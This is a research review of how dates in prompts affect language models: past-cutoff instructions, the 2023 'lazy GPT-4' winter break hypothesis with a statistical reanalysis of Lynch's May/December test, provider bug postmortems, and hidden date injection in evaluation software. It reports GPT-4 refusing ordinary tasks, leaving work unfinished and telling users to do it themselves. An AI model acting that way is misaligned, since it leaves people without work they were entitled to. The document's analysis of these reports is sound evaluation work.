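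Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested two such instructions. Both told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must not use later information, however obvious. The questions were of three kinds:

- Factual questions ask about something that changed, such as who is president of the United States. With a cutoff in 2022, the answer should be Joe Biden.
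- Semantic questions ask for the meaning of a word. "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock if the cutoff is around 2010.
- Counterfactual questions ask about the consequences of an event that the model is supposed not to know about. With a cutoff in 2018, it should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, the instructions succeeded in about 82.5% of factual cases, 70.0% of semantic cases and only 19.2% of counterfactual cases. The models could leave out a later fact when the question asked for it directly, but usually failed to leave out its consequences. Models trained to reason before answering did better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%.

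The definition of success was lenient. On the factual and counterfactual questions, the model only had to choose a different answer after receiving the instruction, so a change that any added text would have caused would also count. On the semantic questions, its definition only had to move closer to the older meaning, by any amount. If the instruction merely changed the wording at random, roughly half of the definitions would pass, so the 70% result is weaker evidence than it appears.

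In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only the factual and counterfactual questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With one of the original instructions, GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the counterfactual questions, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study. The selection of questions may explain part of this large difference, so the 19.2% figure should not be taken as a fixed limit. On a stricter measure that required the correct answer for the chosen cutoff, GPT-4o scored 50.5%.

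That score rose to 64.6% when the model first had to write one short sentence restating its cutoff, and to 66.4% when it also had to recall a relevant fact with its year. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up later facts, which then influence the answer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of the reasoning models in the earlier study, unless their training makes them better at identifying and discarding such facts.

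They also tested how the distance between the cutoff and the event matters, using 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards. Llama-3.3-70B had to say whether a named event had ever occurred, with a cutoff between zero and nine years before the year of the event. With the basic instruction, it correctly answered "no" 67.3% of the time when the cutoff fell in the event's own year and 74.9% when it fell nine years earlier. Restating the cutoff and recalling a relevant fact raised these figures to 91.0% and 89.2%. However, "no" was the right answer at every cutoff, so a prompt that simply made the model more inclined to deny things would also have scored well. Telling the two effects apart would require testing events from before the cutoff, which the model should still acknowledge.

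## Complaints that deployed models changed with the calendar

Daily users of a commercial model usually can't see its full prompt or control the date in it, but they notice when its answers get worse. In late 2023, their complaints about GPT-4 led to the best-known theory of a date effect, that the model worked less in December because people do. Similar complaints at other times of year, some with a known cause, help show how much such reports can establish.

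### GPT-4 in the winter of 2023

In November 2023, many users said GPT-4 had stopped finishing its work. Digital Trends reproduced a 28 November post in which Rohit Krishnan complained that the model rejected a file as too long to convert, wrote only the first three lines of a table and refused to read a link. He blamed OpenAI's safety measures. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that month that his informal tests suggested the complaints might be true. According to CIO Dive, he found that the model could still do the tasks, but its replies directed users to do the work themselves.

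Reports differ on when the problems began. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions refusals after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes months of complaints, with a recent increase in complaints about incomplete answers and code. If the decline started months earlier, winter can't explain all of it.

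On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints through the ChatGPT account on X. It said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that it hadn't intended any such change, and that model behaviour "can be unpredictable". Some readers took this to mean that an unchanged model had started to behave differently, and one asked how that was possible. The date was one possible explanation, because it can change every day without anyone altering the model. In another reply, someone wondered whether models get "seasonal depression", since a model that knows the date and imitates people might be less useful in winter, when most people, who live in the northern hemisphere, are too. The same person suggested that the real problem might be how hard it is for people to judge such a complex system. Someone else asked whether users now expected more or were trying a wider range of tasks.

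OpenAI then clarified, in a follow-up post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that it did not mean the model had changed itself since 11 November. A change in behaviour might affect only some prompts, and customers and employees might take a long time to notice it. The 11 November update, or an earlier one, could therefore have caused the problem, with complaints growing as more people ran into it. Krishnan's post came 17 days after the 11 November update. OpenAI also wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process", and that two training runs on the same data can produce models that refuse at different rates.

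The seasonal idea became known as the winter break hypothesis. Rob Lynch, a product manager, supported it with a test in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when told it was May than when told it was December. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the model's training text from December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

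OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January 2024. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) says that it completes tasks such as writing code more thoroughly, and that OpenAI intended it to reduce "laziness", meaning cases where the model doesn't complete a task. The announcement gives no cause and doesn't mention the date or the season. According to Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive said in early February that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. A drop in complaints after that would not have shown whether the date had caused the laziness, because the model and the month had both changed. Running the old model on the same prompts with a spring date could have separated the two explanations.

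### The 2023 study of ChatGPT's changes

People had similar suspicions about GPT-4 earlier that year. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first release, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

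A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. It also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Neither version was really checking, so the score collapsed because the model's usual guess had changed. The reply distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). The code test had a similar problem, because Chen and colleagues counted whether the output ran unedited. The June version therefore lost marks for adding text around its code, even if the code was correct.

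Chen and colleagues later revised the study and tested 500 primes and 500 composites. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, which would give about 50% accuracy on any balanced set. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

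The two tests used different composites, so the March version's 84.0% does not necessarily contradict the claim that it only guessed. The critics chose products of two primes and left out numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise.

Both sides accepted that behaviour had changed between the two versions, and both could explain the change without reference to the date. A user who saw only the name "GPT-4" might have experienced the switch between versions as a decline between spring and summer. When OpenAI released a preview in January 2024, it also introduced a model name that would always point to the latest GPT-4 Turbo preview. A developer who ran the same test under that name in two different months could also have been testing two models.

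### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Claude users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
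| The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

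The routing bug affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, which explains why their accounts conflicted. While the bug was active, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so if one request went to the wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too. On Google Cloud, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

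On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and complaints rose sharply. Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A user who had seen a few bad answers had little chance of finding causes that took Anthropic weeks to find.

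Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, and load can still affect answers even if nobody decides to reduce quality. The compiler fault, for example, appeared only with certain batch sizes, and batch size depends partly on how many requests arrive together.

Another wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in Claude Code and related products. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model had not changed, and each change affected different users at different times. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Anthropic's, quotes the description of one of the changes. From 26 March, the software cleared Claude's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session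 after more than an hour. A bug then made it do so on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. People who worked without long breaks would not have triggered this bug, so users' schedules affected what they saw.

### Asking the same question every three hours

Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by sending one fixed prompt to one fixed version of a model at regular intervals. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked GPT-4o a multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored each of the 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no significant drift over the three months.

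Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles passed their significance test, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and produced a swing of 0.139 between the highest and lowest points. None lasted 24 hours, but Tschisgale and Wulff argue that the pattern fits a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, though their experiment did not test this.

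Chance could explain much of the result. The analysis covered nearly 90 frequencies and tested each at the 5% level, so about four would be expected to pass even if there were no cycles at all. The overall variance also leaves little for the calendar to explain. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have a variance of

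0.260² / 10 ≈ 0.0068.

The published figures imply an actual variance of about 0.0069. If regular cycles accounted for a fifth of the variance, it should have been about 0.0082. The study therefore gives a good reason to repeat the test with more answers at each time, but only weak evidence that GPT-4o's performance varied in regular cycles.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored the same version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. A program sent the single letter "x" every hour, recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply, and compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next. This comparison can detect a lasting change, but a regular daily cycle would largely cancel out because each set covers a full day.

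Hourly checks over more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes across 189 API endpoints (points of access to a model) at ten providers. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models with openly available parameters, which users might expect to stay the same. The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed the details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

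*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a shorter check of GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance was fairly stable.

### Why complaints cannot test a date effect

The stated date is only one of many things that may differ between an answer in November and an answer in December:

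- The provider may have changed the model version, the system prompt or other software around the model.
- The request may have gone to different hardware, joined a batch of a different size, or reached a server with a bug that affects only some users.
- The model may have sampled different tokens by chance. In Tschisgale and Wulff's experiment, the difference between two averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 from sampling alone.
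- The users may have changed. They may bring longer or harder tasks at the end of the year, notice more faults as they gain experience, or look for laziness after reading that others have found it.

A complaint usually records the bad answer and little about the other conditions that may have affected it. More complaints of the same kind do not solve this problem, because a single update or news story can affect thousands of people. An increase in complaints supports a date effect only if the increase is more likely with such an effect than without one. Users complained about GPT-4 before July 2023 and about Claude in August 2025 and spring 2026, so a wave of complaints in December does not require a winter explanation. People are also more likely to think of a seasonal cause when complaints happen to come in winter.

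The complaints don't rule out a date effect either. The word "December" could have made GPT-4's answers slightly shorter while something else caused most of the laziness that people noticed. Researchers can use the complaints to choose a specific behaviour to measure. Krishnan's table was unfinished, for example, so they could count how many rows a model writes when the same request is dated in May and when it is dated in December.

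## The May and December test of GPT-4 Turbo

On 11 December 2023, Rob Lynch posted the results of a test in which he gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task hundreds of times, with a system prompt that set the month as either May or December. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average. The next day Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, wrote that he couldn't reproduce the difference. Lynch's figures are good evidence that his two prompts produced answers of different average length, but much weaker evidence that the season caused the difference. Arawjo's results don't settle either question.

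### What the winter break hypothesis claims

Science Times (2023) attributes one version of the idea to Mike Swoopskee, a ChatGPT user, who suggested that the model may have learned from its training data to slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

Imitating human writing would make a model's answers shorter in December only if four conditions hold. People must write less, or less thoroughly, in December. The training text must show when people wrote it, so that a model can connect the month with the style. That connection must survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A date in the system prompt must be enough to bring out the style in reply to an unrelated request.

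Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that professors and schoolchildren both write about physics on the web, and that a prompt suggesting a professor can lead a model to match the professor's text. A date in the prompt could similarly influence which kind of text the model matches.

The first step is harder to assess for code. GitHub's *Explore the seasons of software development with four full years of data* (2024) shows a jump in activity on Advent of Code, a series of daily programming puzzles that runs from 1 to 25 December, in the last quarter of every year. Some programmers are therefore busier in December. Puzzle solutions also tend to be short, so a model could learn to write shorter code in December without learning anything about people slowing down.

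### Lynch's figures

Lynch's post, which Willison quotes, describes a code completion task in which the model had to implement a piece of machine learning without libraries. He collected 477 answers under each system prompt. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

The post gives no unit for its figures. Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reports them as tokens, and Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports them as characters. They must be characters, because the May average is above 4,096, the maximum number of tokens GPT-4 Turbo could write in one reply.

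A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the difference that random variation between answers would usually produce. Lynch didn't publish the amount of variation, but his other figures imply it. If both groups have n answers and the same standard deviation s, then

t = (mean for May − mean for December) / (s × √(2/n)).

With 954 answers in total, a two-sided p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to t ≈ 5.21. The difference between the means is 212 characters, so

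s ≈ 212 / (5.21 × √(2/477)) ≈ 630 characters.

Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect (d) of about 0.34. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 130 to 290 characters, or 3% to 7% of the May average.

An effect of this size is hard to see in individual answers. If answer lengths were normally distributed, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month made no difference. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Arawjo also thought the difference was too small for users to notice.

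If Zaharia meant random variation between answers when he suggested chance, the p-value makes that explanation very unlikely. Even if Lynch had tried a thousand comparisons and posted only the most striking one, chance would produce a p-value this low in about one in 4,400 such searches. The groups could still have differed in some other way. For example, if Lynch ran all the May requests first, the service may have changed before he ran the December ones. Alternating the two prompts would rule that out.

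### Arawjo's replications

Arawjo argued that Lynch's test was invalid for a different statistical reason, which was that the answer lengths were not normally distributed (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*). He had applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample is consistent with a normal distribution, and it rejected normality at the 5% level.

This matters little with 477 answers in each group. A t-test needs the averages to be approximately normal, and averages of many values usually are, even when the individual values are not. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, shrinks by a factor of √n when n independent values are averaged. A strongly lopsided distribution with a skewness of 2 would therefore give averages with a skewness of 2/√477 ≈ 0.09. Much of this remaining skewness cancels when one average is subtracted from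 another with a similar distribution. The approximation is less accurate for extremely small p-values, so 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ may be wrong by a sizeable factor, but Lynch's result would still be notable after a correction.

The failed replications are a more serious challenge. Ximalaya Technology Team describes a user who collected 80 answers for each month with ChainForge, a tool for comparing prompts, and got p ≈ 0.089. The account doesn't name the user, but it was probably Arawjo, who leads the development of ChainForge. In an update posted on 12 December and reproduced by Science Times, he wrote that he "still" couldn't reproduce the result "at N=240", which could mean 240 answers per month or 240 in total.

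The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. The table gives the power of a two-sided t-test at the 5% level for an effect as large as Lynch's and for one half that size. It includes the smaller effect because people tend to publicise striking results, and the first published estimate of an effect is often too high.

| Answers per month | Where the number comes from | Power if d = 0.34 | Power if d = 0.17 |
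|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | First replication | 56% | 19% |
| 120 | Second replication, if 240 is the total | 74% | 26% |
| 240 | Second replication, if 240 is per month | 96% | 45% |
| 477 | Lynch's test | over 99% | 74% |

A replication with 80 answers for each month would have a 44% chance of missing an effect as large as Lynch's. Reducing that chance to 20% would take about 140 answers for each month.

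The p-value of 0.089 is also weaker evidence against an effect than the word "failed" suggests. With 80 answers per month, it corresponds to an effect of about 0.27 in either direction. If the December answers were again shorter, the replication's estimate was close to Lynch's, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.58. Such a result would be about four times as likely if the true effect were 0.34 as if there were no effect. If the December answers were longer, the replication would be strong evidence against an effect of Lynch's size. Ximalaya Technology Team doesn't give the direction, which matters more here than whether the p-value fell below 0.05.

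The second replication is better evidence against Lynch's result if it used 240 answers per month, because it would then have had only a 4% chance of missing an effect as large as his. If it used 240 in total, the chance was 26%. Van der Watt says that Arawjo switched to a test suited to this kind of data and found no significant difference, but doesn't name the test. The usual choice would be a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the values and has almost as much power as a t-test when the data are close to normal. Even with 240 answers per month, the replication would miss an effect half the size of Lynch's more than half the time. Arawjo concluded that ChatGPT has no "seasonal affective disorder", but a non-significant result isn't enough to show that.

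TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions one successful reproduction but doesn't give its sample size or results, so it adds little evidence. Overall, Lynch's two prompts probably produced answers of different average length, though the difference may have been smaller than he found.

### Why two dates cannot represent two seasons

A much larger replication would still have left the winter break hypothesis largely untested. Lynch compared one prompt that indicated May with one that indicated December, and the difference between their averages has three parts:

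observed difference = effect of the season + other effects of the two date strings + random variation between answers.

Collecting more answers to the same pair of prompts reduces the random variation but does not separate the other two parts from each other.

Each date might have its own small effect on the length of the answer, unrelated to the season. If these effects had a standard deviation of 150 characters (3.5% of the May average), the difference between two randomly chosen dates would have a standard deviation of 150 × √2 ≈ 212 characters, the same as the difference Lynch found. About one pair of dates in three would differ by at least that much, even if both dates were in May. The 150 is only illustrative, but Lynch's test can't show that the real figure for GPT-4 Turbo was lower.

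With twenty dates from each month, the same date effects would make the monthly averages differ by only about 150 × √(2/20) ≈ 47 characters (one standard deviation). Lynch could have spread the same 954 answers over forty dates, with about 24 answers for each, so this design needn't have cost more than the original test, which Ximalaya Technology Team puts at about $28 per run. Random variation and date effects together would then give a standard error of about 62 characters, and a difference of 212 would still be more than three times that.

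The experiment would also need a control that changes a number other than the date. According to thegeek.games, Lynch wrote that others could reproduce his result by varying "the date number" in the system message. If he changed a 5 to a 12, for example, a suitable control would make the same change to a version number elsewhere in the prompt. If that also shortened the answers by 5%, holidays would not be needed to explain the result.

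The time since the model's knowledge cutoff is another possible explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff was April 2023, so if both of Lynch's dates were in 2023, May was one month after the cutoff and December was eight months after it. Comparing December 2023 with May 2024 would separate the two explanations. The December answers should be shorter if the winter break hypothesis is right, and the May answers should be shorter if answers shorten with time since the cutoff.

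Results from other months would also help test the holiday explanation. If the model has learned when people take holidays, its answers should be shorter in late December than in early December, and perhaps shorter in August too. If they were also shorter in March and October, a winter break would be a poor description of the pattern.

Even with many dates, a single coding task can't represent everything that people ask a model to do. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers measure a model on particular prompts and assume the result applies to all similar ones. The researchers gave GPT-4 simple tasks, such as counting the items in a list or finding a median, usually with 500 trials per condition. Seemingly trivial differences in the wording or the input changed its accuracy by far more than random variation could explain. A December effect on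 one machine-learning exercise could therefore disappear or reverse on another. Testing for it properly would require many tasks, each run under the same set of dates.

### Shorter answers and less effort

Lynch measured only the length of the answers, not their quality. TechRadar nevertheless described the result as GPT-4 Turbo being about 5% less productive in the holiday season. The difference of 212 characters is roughly five lines of code, which might have been an essential function or unneeded comments and an introductory paragraph. Lynch could have checked whether the December answers were worse by running the code against tests and counting the functions that the model left for the user to write.

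The average also doesn't show how the difference was distributed. It could fall by 5% because every December answer was 5% shorter, which users would hardly notice, or because one in ten stopped about halfway and the rest were unchanged, which would give some users good reason to complain. A standard deviation of 630 characters is compatible with either pattern. The second would fit the complaints about unfinished tables and code much better, and counting incomplete answers would distinguish the two.

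### Later evidence about months

The closest later evidence comes from Zahran and colleagues, who tested six open models in 2026. They measured how far each real date from 2024 to 2026 shifted a model's next-token probabilities from those under a baseline date. For two Llama models, the month explained 41–63% of the variation in the logarithm of this shift, while the year explained 3–11%. In Llama-3.2-3B, January dates shifted the output 5.0 times as much as the median date did, and December dates 2.1 times as much. Dates in the same month can therefore have similar effects, which makes a seasonal influence somewhat more plausible than if every date acted independently.

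However, the baseline date for the Llama models was 14 July, so January was the month furthest from it. The Llama template also gives the knowledge cutoff as December 2023, which may make nearby months unusual for another reason. Zahran and colleagues note that they can't separate these two explanations without a second baseline. Their measure also doesn't show the direction of the change, so a large shift in December could mean longer answers, shorter answers or different words. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the year mattered more than the month, explaining 83–95% of the variation.

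They also compared the lengths of answers to the same question under two dates from 2024 to 2026. The average difference ranged from 5% for the Mistral model to 27% for SmolLM3-3B. These differences look at least as large as Lynch's, but they count both increases and decreases in length, which would cancel out in Lynch's averages. They show that changing the date can easily alter the length of an individual answer, but not that any month makes answers shorter overall.

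Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models and found no consistent trend in accuracy across the dates of 2024, which is evidence against a general seasonal decline in those models. But they looked for a steady rise or fall over the year, which could miss a dip confined to December. Their result also doesn't rule out shorter answers, since a model can write less without becoming less accurate.

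## Dates added to prompts without the evaluator's choice

Rob Lynch wrote May and December into his system prompt himself. Many evaluators never write a date, but their models receive one through *hidden date injection*, in which a chat template or provider adds the current date to the finished prompt. Someone who runs the same test on two days may therefore be performing a date swap by accident, and the saved results rarely show that the date changed.

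### How the date gets into the prompt

An evaluator who runs an open model usually passes a list of messages to a function in Hugging Face's library, and the model's chat template turns the list into a single text. The Llama 3.2 template uses the value of a setting named `date_string` if the caller has supplied one. Otherwise it writes the computer's date, or 26 Jul 2024 if the library is too old to have a clock function. On 12 February 2025, an evaluator whose only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant" would have sent this text, apart from the markers around it:

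```
Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
Today Date: 12 Feb 2025

You are a helpful assistant
```

All six templates that Zahran and colleagues studied print a fixed cutoff immediately before the date, which changes every day. The cutoffs range from October 2023 for Mistral to June 2025 for SmolLM3. The date format also varies, with "14 Jul 2026" for Llama, "July 14, 2026" for IBM's Granite and "2026-06-17" for gpt-oss.

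Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* describes the clock function as equivalent to a standard Python command that returns the computer's local time. Two computers in different time zones can therefore write different dates at the same moment. A test that runs past midnight can also contain two dates if the software formats each prompt just before sending it.

Supplying a system message can remove the date. The Granite and Mistral templates put the date in a default system message, which they use only if the caller doesn't supply one. If an evaluator runs Mistral once without a system message and once with "Be concise", the second prompt also lacks the date, so the evaluator can't attribute a difference in accuracy to the instruction alone.

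A developer can also change the template without changing the model. In the Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared the output of two versions of a template a few days after an update. The new version added the cutoff date and today's date by default. Another user complained of "massive headaches" and wanted users to add such text explicitly.

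GPT-5.1 gets its date from OpenAI's servers, but a provider can also add one to an open model whose template has none. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3, accessed through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. They left the system prompt empty and gave the model no tools or internet access. When they asked for today's date, it correctly answered 10 July 2026 and said the date came from its context. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but it would be very unlikely to guess the exact day. The reply doesn't show whether OpenRouter or the company running the model added the date.

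### Published prompts that state the date

The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has a fixed cutoff at the end of January 2026 and the same placeholder for the date and time as the Opus 5 prompt. If Anthropic's software fills in both the date and the time, the prompt can change within a single day.

The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same placeholder and a cutoff at the end of June 2026. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the placeholder appears only once, a few lines from the end, which makes sense for caching. A provider can save computation by reusing its work on the opening text that many conversations share. If the date were at the top, the provider couldn't reuse its work on anything after it whenever the date changed.

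Meta publishes an example prompt for Llama 3.1 with the date "23 July 2024" at the top, just below the knowledge cutoff. The template abbreviates the month. An evaluator who copies the example would send a different date, in a different format, than one who uses the template.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to reproduce deployment conditions. Using Vietnamese questions, Phan and Nguyen found that the same date can have a much larger effect in the question than in the system prompt, so matching the date without matching its position may not be enough.

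### What evaluation software records

Most evaluators use software that formats a benchmark's questions (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions), sends them to a model and scores the replies. Zahran and colleagues inspected eleven widely used packages and leaderboards on 28 August 2026. They found the code that applies the chat template, looked for places where the software itself supplied a date, and checked whether it saved the full text that the model received.

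None of the eleven fixes the date at a chosen value by default. None records the prompt's date as a separate field in its results, although some record when the test ran.

| Software | What applies the chat template | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | The software, if the user asks | The full prompt, if the user turns on sample logging |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | The software, if the user asks | The full prompt, in logs with restricted access |
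| HELM | The software, by default | The full prompt, in its cache of requests |
| lighteval | The software, by default | The full prompt, in its cache and in optional logs |
| OpenCompass | The software, by default | The prompt before the template adds anything |
| EvalPlus | The software, by default | The model's answers only |
| BigCodeBench | The software, by default | The model's answers only |
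| AlpacaEval | The software, in some configurations | Not the full prompt |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | The server, by default | Not the full prompt |
| OpenAI simple-evals | The server | Its own messages, without anything the server adds |
| Qwen2.5-Math evaluation | The software, if the user asks | Not the full prompt |

The audit describes what the software does by default, so it doesn't show that every result from these packages depends on the day of the test. Some templates contain no date, and some packages don't apply a template unless the user asks. A user of lm-evaluation-harness can also pass a date to the template, but has to know about the problem first. Four of the packages either don't save the full prompt or save it only in a cache or log that few readers of the published score will see.

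### What research papers report

Zahran and colleagues also examined papers accepted at six major conferences in 2025 and 2026. They found 69 whose title or abstract named Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 or gpt-oss, and kept the 16 whose teams had run a model with a template that inserts the current date. They excluded a paper if its released code clearly bypassed the template for those runs.

None of the 16 papers reports the date that its prompts contained. Thirteen name the type of GPU (the processor that ran the model), ten give the temperature (a setting that controls random variation) or report greedy decoding, and two give a library version. These researchers evidently wanted their results to be reproducible and probably didn't know that their prompts contained a date.

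The released code doesn't establish which dates the prompts contained, and no team published logs of its full prompts. Three teams released code that can produce a fixed date, but their papers don't mention it, and that code may not have produced the published results. Another team's code requires a version of Hugging Face's library without the clock function, so its Llama 3.2 prompts would contain the date 26 July 2024.

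The audit covered a small and selective sample of sixteen papers about three families of models. None reported the date, but even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with up to about a fifth of such papers reporting it (the upper end of a 95% interval). The audit is still good evidence that reporting the date was not normal practice.

### When the run date is the wrong date

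Anyone repeating an old test should know that the date the model received may not be the date on which the test ran. Llama 3.1 receives 26 July 2024 by default. Llama 3.2's template normally inserts the current date, but the model can still receive a different one.

Zahran and colleagues found an example in the Open LLM Leaderboard's logs for Llama-3.2-3B. The test ran on 27 September 2024, but the prompts are dated 26 July 2024, 63 days earlier. Someone who reran the test with the date set to 27 September would send the model a different prompt from the original. An old library would also explain the same date in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*.

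Upgrading the library can therefore change the date in a Llama 3.2 prompt from July 2024 to the current date. If the score changes after the upgrade, the new date or the new numerical code could have contributed. The evaluator can separate the two effects by running the new version with the old date.

The fixed date in Llama 3.1 can also give false reassurance. Suppose a laboratory runs Llama 3.1 every month to check that its equipment still gives the same results. The outputs never change, so the laboratory concludes that its monthly tests of Llama 3.2 are comparable too, even though the Llama 3.2 prompts have had a new date each month.

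OpenAI's simple-evals writes 1 April 2024 into two of its system prompts, regardless of when the test runs. If a provider also adds the current date on its server, the model receives two conflicting dates.

### Two models tested three weeks apart

Suppose an evaluator tests model A on 2 March and model B on 23 March, using templates that insert the current date. Let S_A(d) and S_B(d) be their scores when the stated date is d. The evaluator reports

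S_B(23 March) − S_A(2 March),

which equals

[S_B(2 March) − S_A(2 March)] + [S_B(23 March) − S_B(2 March)].

The first bracket compares the models under the same date. The second is the change in B's score caused by the date, and has nothing to do with A. The following invented scores show how this can mislead:

| Stated date | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 70.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 points |
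| 23 March | 70.5% | 71.5% | +1.0 point |

The evaluator sees only A's 70.0% and B's 71.5% and reports a 1.5-point lead for B, which is larger than B's lead on either date. The score changes in this example are realistic, since Zahran and colleagues found that scores typically differed by about two points between two plausible dates. A lead of 15 points would be much less likely to result from a difference in dates.

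Using the same date for both models removes the second bracket, but the result can still depend on the date, as in the example, where A wins under one date and B under the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that consistently helped or hurt all the models they tested, so an evaluator can't simply pick a neutral date. If the models are close, the evaluator should compare them under several dates and average the differences.

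### A test without a date and a product with one

An added date can also make a model behave differently in use than in testing. Suppose a company tests Qwen3 on its own computers, where the template adds no date, and then offers it to customers through a provider that adds one. If customers get worse answers, the cause may be the date, the provider's hardware, its numerical precision or other text it adds. The company can check whether the date matters by rerunning its local tests with and without it.

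The test without a date would poorly predict the product's answers to time-sensitive questions, even if the model handled dates perfectly, because the model would have to assume a date in the test. The test would also miss any behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular year.

The same gap can arise with Claude, because researchers commonly test it through the API, without the system prompts that give it the date in Anthropic's apps. Researchers who copy the published prompt and fill in the date would still leave out the unpublished parts.

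### Pinning, logging or removing the date

Pinning the date works well when the evaluator controls the whole prompt, as the identical repeat runs of Zahran and colleagues showed. For Llama, the evaluator can set `date_string` when formatting the messages, because Hugging Face passes extra settings to the template. The setting has no effect if the template doesn't use that name, so the evaluator should check the finished prompt. If the template has no date setting, the evaluator can edit the template or replace the part of the prompt that contains the date.

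The pinned date will become outdated. If a company tests with the date set to 14 July 2026 and sells its product throughout 2027, no customer will receive the prompt it tested. Repeating the tests with dates from the period of use would better show how the product behaves for customers, though it requires more test runs.

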